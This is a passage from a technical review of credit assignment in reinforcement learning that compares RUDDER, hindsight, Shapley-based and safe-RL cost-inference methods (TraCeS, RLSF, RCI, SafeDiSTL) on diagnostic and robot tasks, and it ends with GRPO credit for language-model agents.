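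These learning times do not show how accurately RUDDER divided the reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that RUDDER solved one of the artificial tasks while the network's early predictions were still too inaccurate to serve as a critic. An agent choosing between two actions only needs to know which is better. In the inspection example, rewards of −5 for skipping and −1 for inspecting would teach the right choice just as well as the correct −20 and −2.

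### When the middle of the episode hides the choice

Harutyunyan and colleagues built a task called Delayed Effect to test an agent that cannot see the consequence of its choice until the end. The agent chooses between two actions, then passes through a chain of states that look the same whichever action it chose. The final state gives a reward of +1 or −1, depending on the first choice. They averaged all results over 100 runs.

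In a chain of length 5 with no random rewards, an agent whose critic bootstrapped after three steps failed to learn good estimates. The same failure occurs in the plant whose readings do not show whether the agent inspected. Monte Carlo returns solved this problem but were sensitive to noise. In the noisy version, each middle state added a random reward with a standard deviation of 2, as large as the difference between the good and bad endings.

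State-conditional hindsight was the most robust as the noise increased. Only the final state carries information about the first action, so the middle states have a hindsight ratio of 1 and their random rewards drop out of the estimate. Return-conditional hindsight performed about the same as the ordinary policy-gradient baseline. It uses only the total return, and Harutyunyan and colleagues explain that modelling the noise in that total is as hard as learning the values directly.

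Harutyunyan and colleagues' Shortcut task is one of the few used to compare estimated credit with a known answer. Each state in a chain offers a shortcut to the end or a step along the longer route. Reaching the end gives a reward of 1, every step subtracts 1, and there is a 10% chance of jumping straight to the end. They held the policy fixed, ran 1,000 episodes, estimated the advantage of taking the shortcut, and compared the estimates with the exact value calculated from the rules.

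The standard estimate was poor when the agent rarely took the shortcut, and the hindsight estimates were consistently more accurate. If the agent takes the shortcut from the first state 1% of the time, a standard estimate has about 10 examples in 1,000 runs. In about 99 other runs the agent jumps to the end by luck. A hindsight method can use those runs too, because it estimates how likely the shortcut was given that the agent arrived so early. The result is good evidence that hindsight can estimate the value of a rare action. But the experiment tests an average over many runs, so it does not show whether the method would identify the responsible action in a particular run.

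### Delay and noise together

Ramesh and colleagues independently varied two difficulties, the length of the delay and the amount of random reward, to see when hindsight is worth using. They compared R-HCA, their reward-conditional method, with COCOA and with actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a critic together.

The first task is based on deciding in the morning whether to carry an umbrella in case it rains later. At the first of 50 steps, the agent sees one of two contexts and picks one of two actions. Only this first action affects the rewards. The reward on each of the first 49 steps is −0.08 or +0.12 at random. The reward on the last step is +0.02 if the first action matched the context and −0.02 if it did not.

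The right and wrong choices therefore differ by 0.04, while the random rewards in an episode add up to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7. An agent that only compared average returns would need about 2,500 episodes of each action in each context before the difference reached two standard errors. That is about 10,000 episodes in total, which would use the entire training budget of 500,000 steps.

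Ramesh and colleagues first gave R-HCA and COCOA the exact hindsight probabilities, so errors in a learned model could not affect the comparison. They measured how likely each agent was to choose correctly at the first step. COCOA learned much more slowly than R-HCA, because it credits each reward in full to the action taken at the same step, and nearly all of those rewards were noise. When the agents had to learn the hindsight model too, R-HCA again learned faster than COCOA over 10 random seeds, and both beat actor-critic agents with λ set to 0, 0.8 or 1.

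State-conditional hindsight, the best method on Delayed Effect, did no better than the actor-critic agents on the umbrella task. This is probably because every later state in the umbrella task records the first action, which makes the method behave much like REINFORCE. The two tasks look very similar, but the middle states in Delayed Effect do not record the first action.

The umbrella task also has one feature that suits reward-conditional methods. Its final reward takes values that the random rewards never take, so a hindsight model can easily identify it.

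In the second task, Planned Catch, a fruit falls for 39 steps and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of a grid five columns wide. The paddle freezes after the first $L$ steps, so when $L$ is small the agent must position it early. The agent receives +1 for catching the fruit and −1 for missing it. Every earlier step gives a random reward of $+\kappa$ or $-\kappa$. Ramesh and colleagues trained agents for a million steps and then measured their average return with the random rewards switched off.

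When only the first 4 steps counted and κ was 1.5, the actor-critic agent failed almost entirely, while R-HCA did well. As $L$ increased, R-HCA's results stayed about the same, while the actor-critic agent improved and became competitive when the paddle could move until the end. COCOA usually did worse than R-HCA. When κ was 0.5, however, the actor-critic agent did best at nearly every value of $L$.

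A long delay alone therefore does not make a critic fail. The actor-critic agent used λ = 0.8, so an error 35 steps after an action has a weight of only about 0.0004. The agent could still succeed if its critic passed the outcome back over many episodes, as in the theoretical example. The higher noise apparently kept the critic's predictions too inaccurate for this. The noise in an episode's total has a standard deviation of about 9 when κ is 1.5 and 3 when κ is 0.5, while the difference between catching and missing is 2.

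Hindsight methods lost their advantage on two standard tasks with frequent feedback. In CartPole, where the agent earns 1 point for each step it keeps a pole balanced, the actor-critic agent learned slightly faster than R-HCA and COCOA, although all three came close to the best score. In Lunar Lander, the agent lands a small spacecraft and gets rewards that depend on its speed, tilt and leg contact. Every hindsight method lagged far behind the actor-critic agent on this task. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that such mixed rewards make it hard for a hindsight model to learn which action caused which reward.

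That explanation is only a hypothesis, but it matters for harms whose cost depends on several things at once. The cost of an industrial accident, for instance, may depend on the original fault, the speed of the emergency response and the price of spare parts, a complexity that the umbrella task lacks.

### Keys, apples and doors

Key-to-door tasks are a common test of long-term credit assignment. In the first room, the agent can pick up a key, which earns no reward. It then collects apples for reward in a second room, and in the last room it can open a door only if it has the key. The benefit of picking up the key therefore comes only after the agent has collected plenty of unrelated reward from the apples.

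Mesnard and colleagues used two versions of the task in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In the easier one, each apple and the door are worth 1 point. In the other, the door is still worth 1, but all the apples in an episode are worth either 1 or 10, at random. With ten apples, the total could differ by 90 points between episodes for reasons unrelated to the key, so a high total would be weak evidence that the agent had learned to pick it up. Mesnard and colleagues therefore also measured how often agents picked up the key and opened the door, and their method beat the baselines on both this measure and total reward.

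Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA in a similar environment. Ramesh and colleagues point out that this environment has no random reward at the first step, where the agent must pick up the key, so it is less likely to expose COCOA's weakness with immediate rewards. *Look Back* (2026) ran COCOA on a linear key-to-door task with random apple-like rewards, using five trials, and on a task that interleaves several choices and their outcomes. COCOA's performance varied considerably more between random seeds than that of *Look Back*'s own simulator-based method, even though COCOA updated its policy about four times as often as some of the other methods. With this much variation, a single successful training run is weak evidence that a credit method works.

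In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021), Raposo and colleagues examined the credit their method assigned, which spiked clearly when the agent picked up the key. The spike remained when they replaced the 5-point reward for opening the door with a 1-point penalty for every step in the last room. Presumably the key was now valuable because it let the agent leave sooner and avoid further penalties, so the method had linked an early action to a harm it prevented. This evidence is more informative than a learning curve, though a spike in the right place doesn't show that its size is right.

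### Learning without correct credit, and the reverse

Li and colleagues built a task called Fork in which only the first of 100 actions affects the final reward. The right action raises that reward by 1 on average, but every reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 10. They compared their counterfactual Shapley method with REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm with a critic. A run counted as a success if the agent gave the right action a probability above 0.9 for 200 episodes in a row.

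Across 1,000 runs, the Shapley method succeeded every time, REINFORCE about 58% of the time and PPO about 5%. Li and colleagues explain that REINFORCE's policy drifted randomly and settled on the right action in roughly half the runs, as we would expect by chance with two actions. PPO's policy barely changed. REINFORCE's higher success rate therefore doesn't show that it assigned credit much better than PPO, because a method can score higher by luck even when the score is based on the responsible action.

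In SkillLuck, another task used by Li and colleagues, several other methods learned as well as the Shapley method or better when there was no added noise. They separately checked the credit itself and found that none of the other methods they tested assigned all of it correctly, but these errors evidently did not prevent learning in the noiseless case. With noise of standard deviation 3, the Shapley method beat all the others.

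An agent may also fail to learn well even when credit is assigned well. In the Combinatorial Lock, an agent must choose correctly at every step, for up to 25 steps, while each step also offers a smaller immediate reward for giving up. Li and colleagues started every run with one successful episode in memory, so that no agent would fail just because it never found a success. Only the Shapley method combined with a form of replay that repeatedly retrains on episodes containing high-credit actions worked beyond 10 steps. The Shapley method without replay failed, and so did PPO with replay.

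Episode counts also leave out the simulated reruns that the Shapley method needs. On Fork, the method needed a quarter as many episodes as PPO, but half as many simulated steps. On the Combinatorial Lock, where it used 16 reruns per episode, it lost its advantage once the reruns were included. Sixteen reruns may be little extra computation for someone tracing one serious accident, but 16 per episode may be a lot for someone training an agent over thousands of episodes.

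### Higher scores in 52 Atari games

The diagnostic tasks are useful because the cause is known, but nearly all have only a few states or a very simple rule, and most have a single responsible action. None described here contains two errors that could each have caused the same harm alone, which is the case where methods disagree most about blame. The outcome also occurs in almost every episode, whereas a serious accident may happen once in thousands of runs and give a critic or hindsight model little to learn from.

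Arjona-Medina and colleagues also tested RUDDER on 52 Atari games, a more varied set of tasks. They compared PPO with RUDDER added to PPO alone, using the same exploration strategy for both. Each agent trained on 200 million frames, with three random seeds per game. At the end of training, RUDDER had the higher score in 29 games. PPO alone matched or beat it in the other 23, with tied reported scores in Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. A fair coin flipped 52 times would come up heads at least 29 times about a quarter of the time, so the overall count is weak evidence that RUDDER helps.

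The results look better in four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards:

| Game | PPO alone | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |

Skiing, which is not among the four, also penalizes missed gates only at the end. Both agents scored about −30,000 there. RUDDER did much worse than the other agent in some games, with final scores of 15,068 versus 32,383 in Hero and 23,367 versus 102,916 in Gopher.

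A higher score doesn't show that the network put the reward in the right place. The agents learned from a weighted mixture of the original and redistributed rewards, with less weight on the redistributed rewards when the network predicted final returns poorly. An agent could therefore score well partly because it gave bad credit little weight. Arjona-Medina and colleagues checked the credit by eye in two games, Bowling and Venture. In Bowling, RUDDER moved reward to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. In Venture, it moved reward to entering a room with treasure and approaching the treasure. These examples are plausible, but nobody had calculated the correct credit.

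They attribute most of the failures to the network, including misplaced rewards in Hero and explaining away in Double Dunk, where later states hide the importance of earlier actions. The final score in Double Dunk fell from −0.3 to −5.1. The problems the theory describes can evidently arise in larger tasks, although one could not tell from the scores alone which problem occurred.

### Tests that score the blame itself

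One of the most direct recent tests of attribution uses SkillLuck, in which the agent's first action leads either to a skill branch, where its last action decides the reward, or to a luck branch, where chance does. Li and colleagues calculated how much credit different methods gave the first and last actions when the agent acted at random. Only the advantage and the Shapley method correctly gave the last action no credit on the luck branch. Li and colleagues also expected the first action to receive more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch, and only the Shapley method assigned credit this way.

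The second requirement is less clear-cut. For an agent that acts at random, both branches have an average return of 0.5, so the first action has zero advantage, and a method that gives it no credit is correct if credit means advantage. Without discounting, the Shapley formula gives the first action 0.125 in a skilful win but 0.25 in a lucky one, because no later action shares the credit in the lucky win. The first action gets more credit on the skilful branch, as expected, only after lucky wins are averaged with lucky losses, which brings its credit on the lucky branch to zero. We can tell from the rules which actions can affect the outcome, but we need a definition of credit to decide how much each deserves.

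Li and colleagues also rated 14 other methods or variants against their four causal requirements and a fifth, that credit should add up to the difference from the baseline return. Only their own method met all five. The ratings are their own judgments, and they designed both that method and the version of the criteria they used. Some of the ratings are disputable. For example, they rate COCOA as failing to credit responsible actions, but COCOA does blame the skipped inspection in the plant when it has an exact hindsight model.

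Selvakumar's method would be easier to score because it marks each step as either a cause or not a cause. In a small task, a researcher can check those marks against the rules and count the mistakes. But the marks don't show when one real cause matters more than another. A test that counts only correct marks would give a method the same score whether it attributed 18 points of expected harm to the skipped inspection or 1.

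Zhang describes the lack of standard benchmarks for credit assignment in language models as a major obstacle, because researchers use different tasks, models and training methods. Zhang proposes a shared set of tests based on exact reruns, with enough repeats to measure the uncertainty and the same amount of computation for every method. The tests would aim to measure a stated difference that other researchers can reproduce, rather than one true credit value that holds under any definition.

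*TempoBench* (2025) already tests attribution against known answers, though it tests language models as investigators rather than reinforcement-learning methods. It generates systems from formal specifications, so a program can verify which earlier events caused an outcome. A model must name the smallest set of necessary causes, so it loses marks for including unnecessary causes as well as for missing necessary ones. *TempoBench* separately tests whether the model can follow the system forwards, and found that models had difficulty with working back to the causes, not with understanding the sequence of events.

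## Simulated safety tasks with one late label per episode

In a simulated safety task, the simulator can measure harm at every step. Outside a simulator, a supervisor may know only that an episode became unsafe, so the learning program has to work out which steps were to blame.

### Costs, limits and cost critics

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function and a limit to the usual states, actions and rewards. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, state the agent's goal as

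$$\max_\pi\ E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, which is never negative, and $b$ is the limit. Suppose that an explosion in the inspection example costs 1, that the limit is 0.05 and that there is no discounting. An agent that skips the inspection with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $0.02 + 0.18p$, so it may skip at most one inspection in six.

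Most methods turn the limit into a price on cost, called the Lagrange multiplier. Papers usually write it as λ, but $\mu$ avoids confusion with the λ of eligibility traces. In the standard form that Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) give in *SafeDiSTL*, the agent tries to maximize

$$J_R(\pi) - \mu\,\big(J_C(\pi) - b\big)$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are its expected total reward and cost. Meanwhile the training program adjusts the price in steps of size $\eta$:

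$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - b)\big)$$

The multiplier $\mu$ rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. If skipping the inspection raised the reward by 1 point, the agent would stop skipping once $\mu$ rose above 5.6, because each skip adds 0.18 to the expected cost.

The multiplier $\mu$ sets how heavily to penalize cost. To determine which actions to penalize, most methods train a cost critic, which predicts the cost still to come. The agent then learns from an action's ordinary advantage minus $\mu$ times its cost advantage, which is defined the same way but with costs in place of rewards. For an agent that skips half the time, a correct cost critic predicts 0.11 at the start and 0.2 after a skip, so skipping has a cost advantage of 0.09. Like any other critic, a cost critic can be slow to propagate a late cost back to earlier predictions,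 and may never do so if its input omits the choice that caused the cost.

Discounting can also loosen the limit. At γ = 0.99, an agent that always skips has an expected discounted cost of 0.073, which would satisfy a limit of 0.1 even though a fifth of its plants explode.

### Penalizing a fixed window before the harm

A stop label marks where a supervisor or an automatic monitor halted an unsafe episode. In the plant, the label would fall on the explosion, or on step 99 if the monitor shuts the plant down when the pressure gauge turns red. Either way, it comes about a hundred steps after the skipped inspection. A verdict on the whole episode is even less informative because it doesn't give a time.

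The simplest approach is to blame everything that happened shortly before the harm. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) did this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They noticed that agents trained by deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate action values, kept repeating catastrophes they had learned to avoid. Once an agent avoids a catastrophe, examples of it disappear from the recent experience used to train the network, so the network forgets it.

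Their remedy is a second network, the fear model $F$, which predicts whether a catastrophe is at most $k$ steps away. After each catastrophe, the program stores the last $k$ states as dangerous and all earlier ones as safe, and it trains the fear model on equal numbers of each. It keeps the dangerous examples permanently. The target for the agent's action values then includes a penalty, scaled by a factor $\beta$:

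$$y_t = r_t + \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - \beta F(s_{t+1})$$

With $k = 20$ in the plant, the program would store the 20 states before an explosion as dangerous and the state in which the agent skipped the inspection as safe. The action values could still carry the penalty back to step 0 over many runs, but only through ordinary temporal-difference learning. Setting $k$ above 100 would not help, because the dangerous states would include the starting state, which every agent visits. Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty's reduction in the agent's reward is small only if the best policy rarely visits dangerous states.

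They justify the window by noting that physical systems change gradually, so a parked car can't be underwater a second later. They also found that a very short window seemed not to help, because it covered only states from which the catastrophe was already unavoidable. In the plant, even a window of 99 steps would begin after the only decision that mattered.

### Giving every step the episode's label

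Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, do without a window. In their method, RLSF, a supervisor marks a segment of an episode as unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. The probability that a whole segment is safe is then the product of the probabilities for its steps. Over a long segment this product collapses towards zero and makes training unstable, so RLSF gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a state-action pair is

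$$p_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \frac{\text{appearances in safe segments}}{\text{all appearances}}$$

RLSF assigns a cost of 1 to any pair whose estimate is below one half and zero to all others.

Suppose the supervisor gives one label per plant. Four in five runs that begin with skipping are safe, so skipping gets an estimate of 0.8 and no cost. If the plant has a red gauge, the state that shows it appears only in unsafe runs, so that state gets a cost of 1. If skipping instead caused an explosion 60% of the time, its estimate would be 0.4. Every routine step after it would also get an estimate of 0.4 if the state records the choice to skip, and RLSF would give all 101 steps a cost of 1. The method assumes that every state-action pair is inherently safe or unsafe, which suits driving too fast but not a choice that raises the probability of a later harm.

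Chirra and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, RLSF may treat a safe step as unsafe if it appears mostly in unsafe segments, but never treats an unsafe step as safe. An agent that meets the limit on the inferred costs therefore also meets it on the true costs. However, overestimating the costs makes the agent too cautious. In a task where a simulated car earns reward by circling inside a boundary, RLSF had a return of 9.4, compared with 14.3 for the best run of an agent given the true costs. Loosening the limit improved RLSF's return.

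The experiments covered 11 standard tasks and three driving scenarios, but only seven of the standard tasks used one label per episode. In the other four, which the paper describes as the most challenging, and in all the driving scenarios, a script labelled every step, so these tests did not include the late-label problem. The obstacles in those four tasks were small and the agent touched them only briefly. In the driving scenarios, untrained agents were so unsafe that every long segment would have had the same label.

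### Multiplying the chances of staying safe

TraCeS keeps the product that RLSF abandons. A network with memory reads the episode and gives each step $k$ a factor $p_k$ between 0 and 1. The factors multiply to the predicted probability that no violation has happened yet:

$$P(\text{no violation by step } t) = \prod_{k=0}^{t} p_k, \qquad \tilde c_k = -\ln p_k$$

A factor of 1 adds no cost, and a factor of 0.5 gives the step an inferred cost $\tilde c_k$ of 0.69. The network learns by matching the product of these factors to the supervisor's labels. To keep at least 90% of episodes acceptable, the agent has to keep its expected total inferred cost below −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. This is stricter than the 90% target because the average of the logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average.

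The method does not require knowing the true cost or its limit. It also passes the network's memory to the policy and the cost critic, which could help when the current state omits an earlier choice.

However, the product estimates whether a violation has already happened, not whether one will happen later. In their main experiments, Low and colleagues labelled the episode so far at regular checkpoints, every 20 steps in the longer tasks. In the plant, all the checkpoints up to step 80 would carry the label "no violation yet", even in runs that later explode. Those labels would push the factors for steps 0 to 80 towards 1, so the blame for skipping the inspection would fall on the last 20 steps. With only a final label, the factors after a skip would have to multiply to 0.8, but the network could put the whole 0.8 at step 0 or step 70, or spread it across the episode. The cost critic would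 then have to assign the blame to the inspection itself, as it would without TraCeS.

Because no factor can exceed 1, an action that lowers the risk gets no credit. Suppose an agent that skipped the inspection can make an emergency repair at step 50, which cuts the risk from 0.2 back to 0.02. If the network fits the final labels exactly, the factors for an episode with both a skip and a repair multiply to 0.98, so the factor for skipping must be at least 0.98. Skipping then has a cost of at most 0.02, and most of the blame falls on agents that don't make the repair. The repair's cost can't be lower than zero, whereas a method that allows negative costs could treat the repair as a benefit.

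### What the 12 tasks measured

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 tasks with simulated robots. In four, a robot runs as fast as it can for 1,000 steps but has to obey a speed limit. In another four, it circles for 500 steps and has to stay inside a boundary. In the last four, it runs down an avenue between safety boundaries for 100 or 200 steps. Each step carries a penalty of 1 if the robot breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and the limit on an episode's total penalty is 25. The simulator produced the labels from the true penalties, which it did not give to TraCeS.

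TraCeS had an average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks. A simpler baseline that also knew neither the cost nor the limit managed this on five. Here are the average costs on four of the tasks:

| Task | TraCeS | Baseline with neither cost nor limit | RLSF, which knows the limit | PPO-Lagrangian, which knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 17.1 | 284.2 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 22.4 | 99.7 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
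| Walker2d | 24.1 | 16.7 | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| CarCircle1 | 11.3 | 28.2 | 33.8 | 23.5 |

PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, exceeded the limit on five of the 12 tasks even with the true costs. The baseline's result on Hopper varied widely across its eight training runs, with a standard deviation of 289, although its return was almost the same as that of TraCeS.

RLSF had lower costs and higher returns than TraCeS on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, though it had the advantage of being given the limit and used more labelled episodes. Still, a method that copies one label onto many steps can evidently train a safe agent, so a low cost is weak evidence that TraCeS assigned blame to the right steps.

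In the main experiments, a 1,000-step episode carried 50 checkpoint labels, so those results also don't test a single late label. Low and colleagues ran a separate test with one label at the end of each of 5,000 episodes. TraCeS stayed below the cost limit on two of four tasks, with costs of 16.6 on Ant and 6.2 on CarRun. It slightly exceeded the limit on AntRun (26.6) and far exceeded it on HalfCheetah (50.8).

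The TraCeS paper examines the inferred costs directly in two ways. First, it finds the step at which the true running total crossed 25 and compares the inferred costs in five-step windows around that step with the episode average, counting higher inferred costs near the crossing as a success. Second, it checks that steps with a true cost of zero have low inferred costs. TraCeS generally did well on both checks.

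These checks are reasonable for speeding, where the harmful decision and its cost occur at the same time. In the plant, skipping the inspection has no immediate cost and comes 100 steps before the violation, so a method that correctly put all the blame there would fail both checks, while one that blamed the last routine step would pass. Even for speeding, the first check is too narrow, because the step that crosses the limit is the 26th costly one and the 25 before it contributed just as much. Low and colleagues describe their inferred costs as useful signals for control and do not claim to recover the hidden true costs.

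### Predicting stop labels in recorded episodes

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set of recorded episodes, so the agent can't try anything new and nobody can ask the supervisor for more labels. The method, RCI, gives an episode a cost of 1 if it has a stop label and 0 if it doesn't, and cuts unsafe episodes off at the label. It then uses RUDDER to set each step's cost to the change in the episode's predicted total cost at that step. In the plant, with perfect predictions, skipping would have a cost of 0.2. A step's cost can also be negative, so an agent would get credit for making the emergency repair.

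They extend RUDDER's first theorem to costs, proving that moving costs within episodes changes neither which policies meet the limit nor which of those is best. As with rewards, this need not hold when γ is below 1. With a limit of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, always skipping would meet the limit if the cost stayed at the explosion, but only because discounting reduces the cost to 0.073. If RCI moved the cost to step 0, it would count as 0.2 and always skipping would exceed the limit.

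Gelo and colleagues point out that the theorem holds even if the predictions are poor, so it can't show that RCI blames the right steps. The training loss they give covers only the prediction for the complete episode, which brings back the problem of explaining away. In their driving task, a transition is unsafe when the agent's car comes within a set distance of another, and the state includes the other cars' positions. A network could therefore fit every label using only the last state, and would then assign the whole cost to the last step. Their plots suggest this did not happen. In three sampled episodes, RCI moved some cost to earlier actions, and the cost critic's predictions rose gradually as the car approached traffic.

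Gelo and colleagues recorded 5,000 episodes in the driving task and 5,000 with a robot arm that has to reach a target without entering a spherical danger zone. They compared RCI with a method that left the cost at the stop label and with a classifier that estimated how dangerous each state was. All three used the same algorithm to learn a policy. For each method, they tried several cost limits and tested the policy with the fewest violations on 1,000 new episodes. They reported that violation rates fell roughly fivefold overall. They found no statistically significant loss of return, although with so few training runs they could have missed a real one.

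RCI and the method that leaves the label unmoved use the same data and policy learner and, according to the theorem, have the same best policy, so the difference in violations probably comes from how easily the cost critic learned. This is good evidence that spreading the cost helps when danger builds up gradually, as when one car closes in on another, but weaker evidence that RCI would find a cause a hundred uneventful steps earlier.

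RCI also handled bad labels better than the other two in the driving task. Gelo and colleagues shifted each stop label by up to 15 steps in either direction in one test, and reversed the safety labels of a random 20% of episodes in another. Low and colleagues tested TraCeS with a similar amount of noise on four tasks, and it exceeded the limit on three of them, with a cost of 49 on Hopper.

Wrong labels are a much bigger problem when harms are rare. If a supervisor reversed 20% of the plant's labels at random, 32% of the runs with a skipped inspection would look unsafe, compared with 21.2% of the inspected ones. The difference would shrink from 18 percentage points to 10.8 but would still be easy to see. But if both explosion probabilities were a thousand times smaller, nearly all the unsafe labels would be mistakes. Detecting the difference at two standard errors would then take about 110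 million runs of each choice, compared with 27,000 with correct labels.

Gelo and colleagues list as a limitation that RCI "captures statistical, not causal, associations" and finds risky situations, not actions that cause harm. In one of their datasets, half the episodes came from an agent trained to drive fast and half from random actions, so a burst of acceleration early in an episode may mainly indicate which of the two was driving. The predicted risk could rise then even if the acceleration did no harm, because the fast driver tends to get too close to other cars later. Elsewhere they write that RCI recovers "meaningful temporal causality" from a single label, but they did not test this by changing an early action and rerunning the episode.

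### Measuring influence through the simulator

SafeDiSTL, by Zheng and colleagues, is designed for teams of agents that share one safety rule, such as three robots pushing a package that must not touch an obstacle. It considers separately when a violation grew and which agents' actions influenced it. It uses a safety margin that the simulator measures at every step, rather than a stop label. In the package example, the margin is how much farther the package is from the obstacle than the required clearance.

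The cost at each step is the amount by which the worst violation so far increased. If the package comes 1, 3 and then 2 centimetres too close, the costs are 1, 2 and 0, and their sum is the worst violation. To find out who influenced it, SafeDiSTL differentiates the episode's smallest margin with respect to each agent's action:

$$z_{i,t} = \left\| \frac{\partial(-\tilde\rho)}{\partial a_{i,t}} \right\|$$

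Here $\tilde\rho$ is a smoothed version of the smallest margin in the episode, and $a_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s action at step $t$. The derivative passes through all later states of the simulation, so a push that brings the package close to an obstacle 50 steps later can have a large sensitivity $z_{i,t}$, even if nothing happens at the time.

When the violation grows, SafeDiSTL divides that step's cost among the agents in proportion to these sensitivities at that step. It uses the sensitivities only for this split, and assigns blame to earlier actions with cost critics and generalized advantage estimation, as other methods do.

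This can leave an early cause with little blame. Suppose one robot sets the package on a collision course and then moves away, and only a second robot can influence the package when it hits the obstacle. The second robot gets the entire direct cost. Each robot's cost critic learns mainly from that robot's own share, so the first robot's early push may get hardly any blame, even though its sensitivity was large. The sensitivity also ignores direction, so a robot that pushed the package away from the obstacle can get as much cost as one that pushed it closer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem with direction and note that the method needs either a differentiable simulator or many extra simulations.

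In the package task with one obstacle, SafeDiSTL's robots reached the goal without a violation in 35.6% of episodes, compared with at most 8.8% for the three other algorithms. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL's rate fell to 3.5%. Zheng and colleagues also tested a version that divided the same costs equally among the agents. Its success rate was at most 5.6% with one obstacle. In a navigation task where four agents must stay within communication range, its rate was 2.6%, compared with 43.9% for SafeDiSTL.

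The equal split did better on a third task, in which agents control how many vehicles enter a city centre. It completed 79% as many trips as agents with no safety rule, while SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many, and both almost eliminated overloading. Dividing blame by influence therefore seems to help on only some tasks. These results don't show whether the method identified the step at which a violation became likely.

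### How far back the causes lie

None of these benchmarks has a long stretch of irrelevant actions between a harm and its cause, as the inspection example does. In the tasks used for TraCeS, and in most of those used for RLSF, the cost at each step depends on the robot's current speed or position. A robot needs some time to speed up or drift across a boundary, but it can usually correct itself until shortly before the violation. The same is true of a car approaching another car and a robot arm approaching a danger zone.

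The cost limit of 25 does make some early actions matter later. A robot that breaks the speed limit 20 times at the start of a 1,000-step episode may cross the cost limit hundreds of steps later. But each early offence already has its own cost, and the robot can still stay within the cost limit by slowing down.

Two years before TraCeS, Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, used safety rules that depended on past behaviour. In some tasks, a robot's average speed over the last 50 steps had to stay below a threshold. In others, it could spend no more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. Agents that received a summary of the past obeyed the rules better in three of the seven robot tasks, and an agent without the summary still did fairly well in most. The relevant past was at most 50 steps long, and the offending behaviour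 usually continued up to the violation.

Low and colleagues tested something closer to a delayed harm in a small experiment where a human supervisor watched a simulated robot and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. A robot can lose its balance some time before it falls. After training on 100 labelled episodes per run, the robot did not fall in 67% of episodes with TraCeS, compared with 50% with RLSF. Low and colleagues did not check which steps TraCeS blamed for the falls.

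The traffic task probably has the longest build-up, because vehicles that enter the city centre stay there for a while and add to later congestion. However, no single early decision causes the overload, and the simulator measures congestion throughout. Researchers could build a more direct test from the key-to-door tasks by putting a stop label at the door whenever the agent arrives without the key. They could then check whether a method assigns the blame to the first room, where the agent left the key.

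## Training experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn, it writes out some reasoning, takes an action such as running a search or editing a file, and reads the result. When it finishes, a program usually checks the outcome and returns a single verdict of success or failure. The safety tasks with one late label posed the same problem, but here each action is a passage of text with countless alternatives, and the agent often sees only part of what its actions changed. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found that single verdicts become less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers mostly respond by creating a signal for each step.

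### One verdict for every turn

Many of these experiments start from Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the *DeepSeekMath* paper introduced in 2024. GRPO has no critic. It runs the agent several times on the same task, often eight, and compares the results. If run $i$ gets the reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Every token in the run, meaning every word or word fragment that the model wrote, gets this same advantage.

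Suppose an agent has ten turns to update a company's customer addresses and then list the customers who moved. At turn 2 it overwrites the only copy of the old addresses, so it can no longer tell who moved. It makes no mistakes in the other turns, but the task fails. The agent overwrites the file this way in 95% of runs. When it saves a copy first, it always succeeds.

If seven runs in a group of eight overwrite the file and one saves a copy, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the successful run gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failed run gets −0.38. All ten turns of a failed run get that −0.38, so the eight faultless turns after the mistake get as much blame as the mistake.

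As in the inspection example, the blame on the faultless turns can average out over time, but only if some groups contain both outcomes. About 66% of this agent's groups would contain eight failures, which makes every reward equal the mean and every advantage zero. If the agent overwrote the file 99% of the time, 92% of groups would give no training signal. When harm is rare, most groups give no signal because all their runs are harmless. This is true of over 99% of groups for an agent that causes harm once in 1,000 runs, and when a harm occurs, every turn of that run gets an advantage of −2.65.

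Zhang describes how such coarse credit led agents trained with the RAGEN framework into an "echo trap". The agents repeated the same actions because the training signal was too noisy to separate useful actions from redundant ones.

### Estimating what each turn is worth

The traditional remedy is a learned critic, usually called a value network in this field. With a perfect critic, the predicted chance of success in the address example is 5% before turn 2 and zero after the agent overwrites the file. Overwriting therefore gets −0.05, saving a copy would get +0.95, and the later turns get zero. The blame falls on the right turn, but it is small because the agent usually overwrites the file, so the predicted chance of success was already low.

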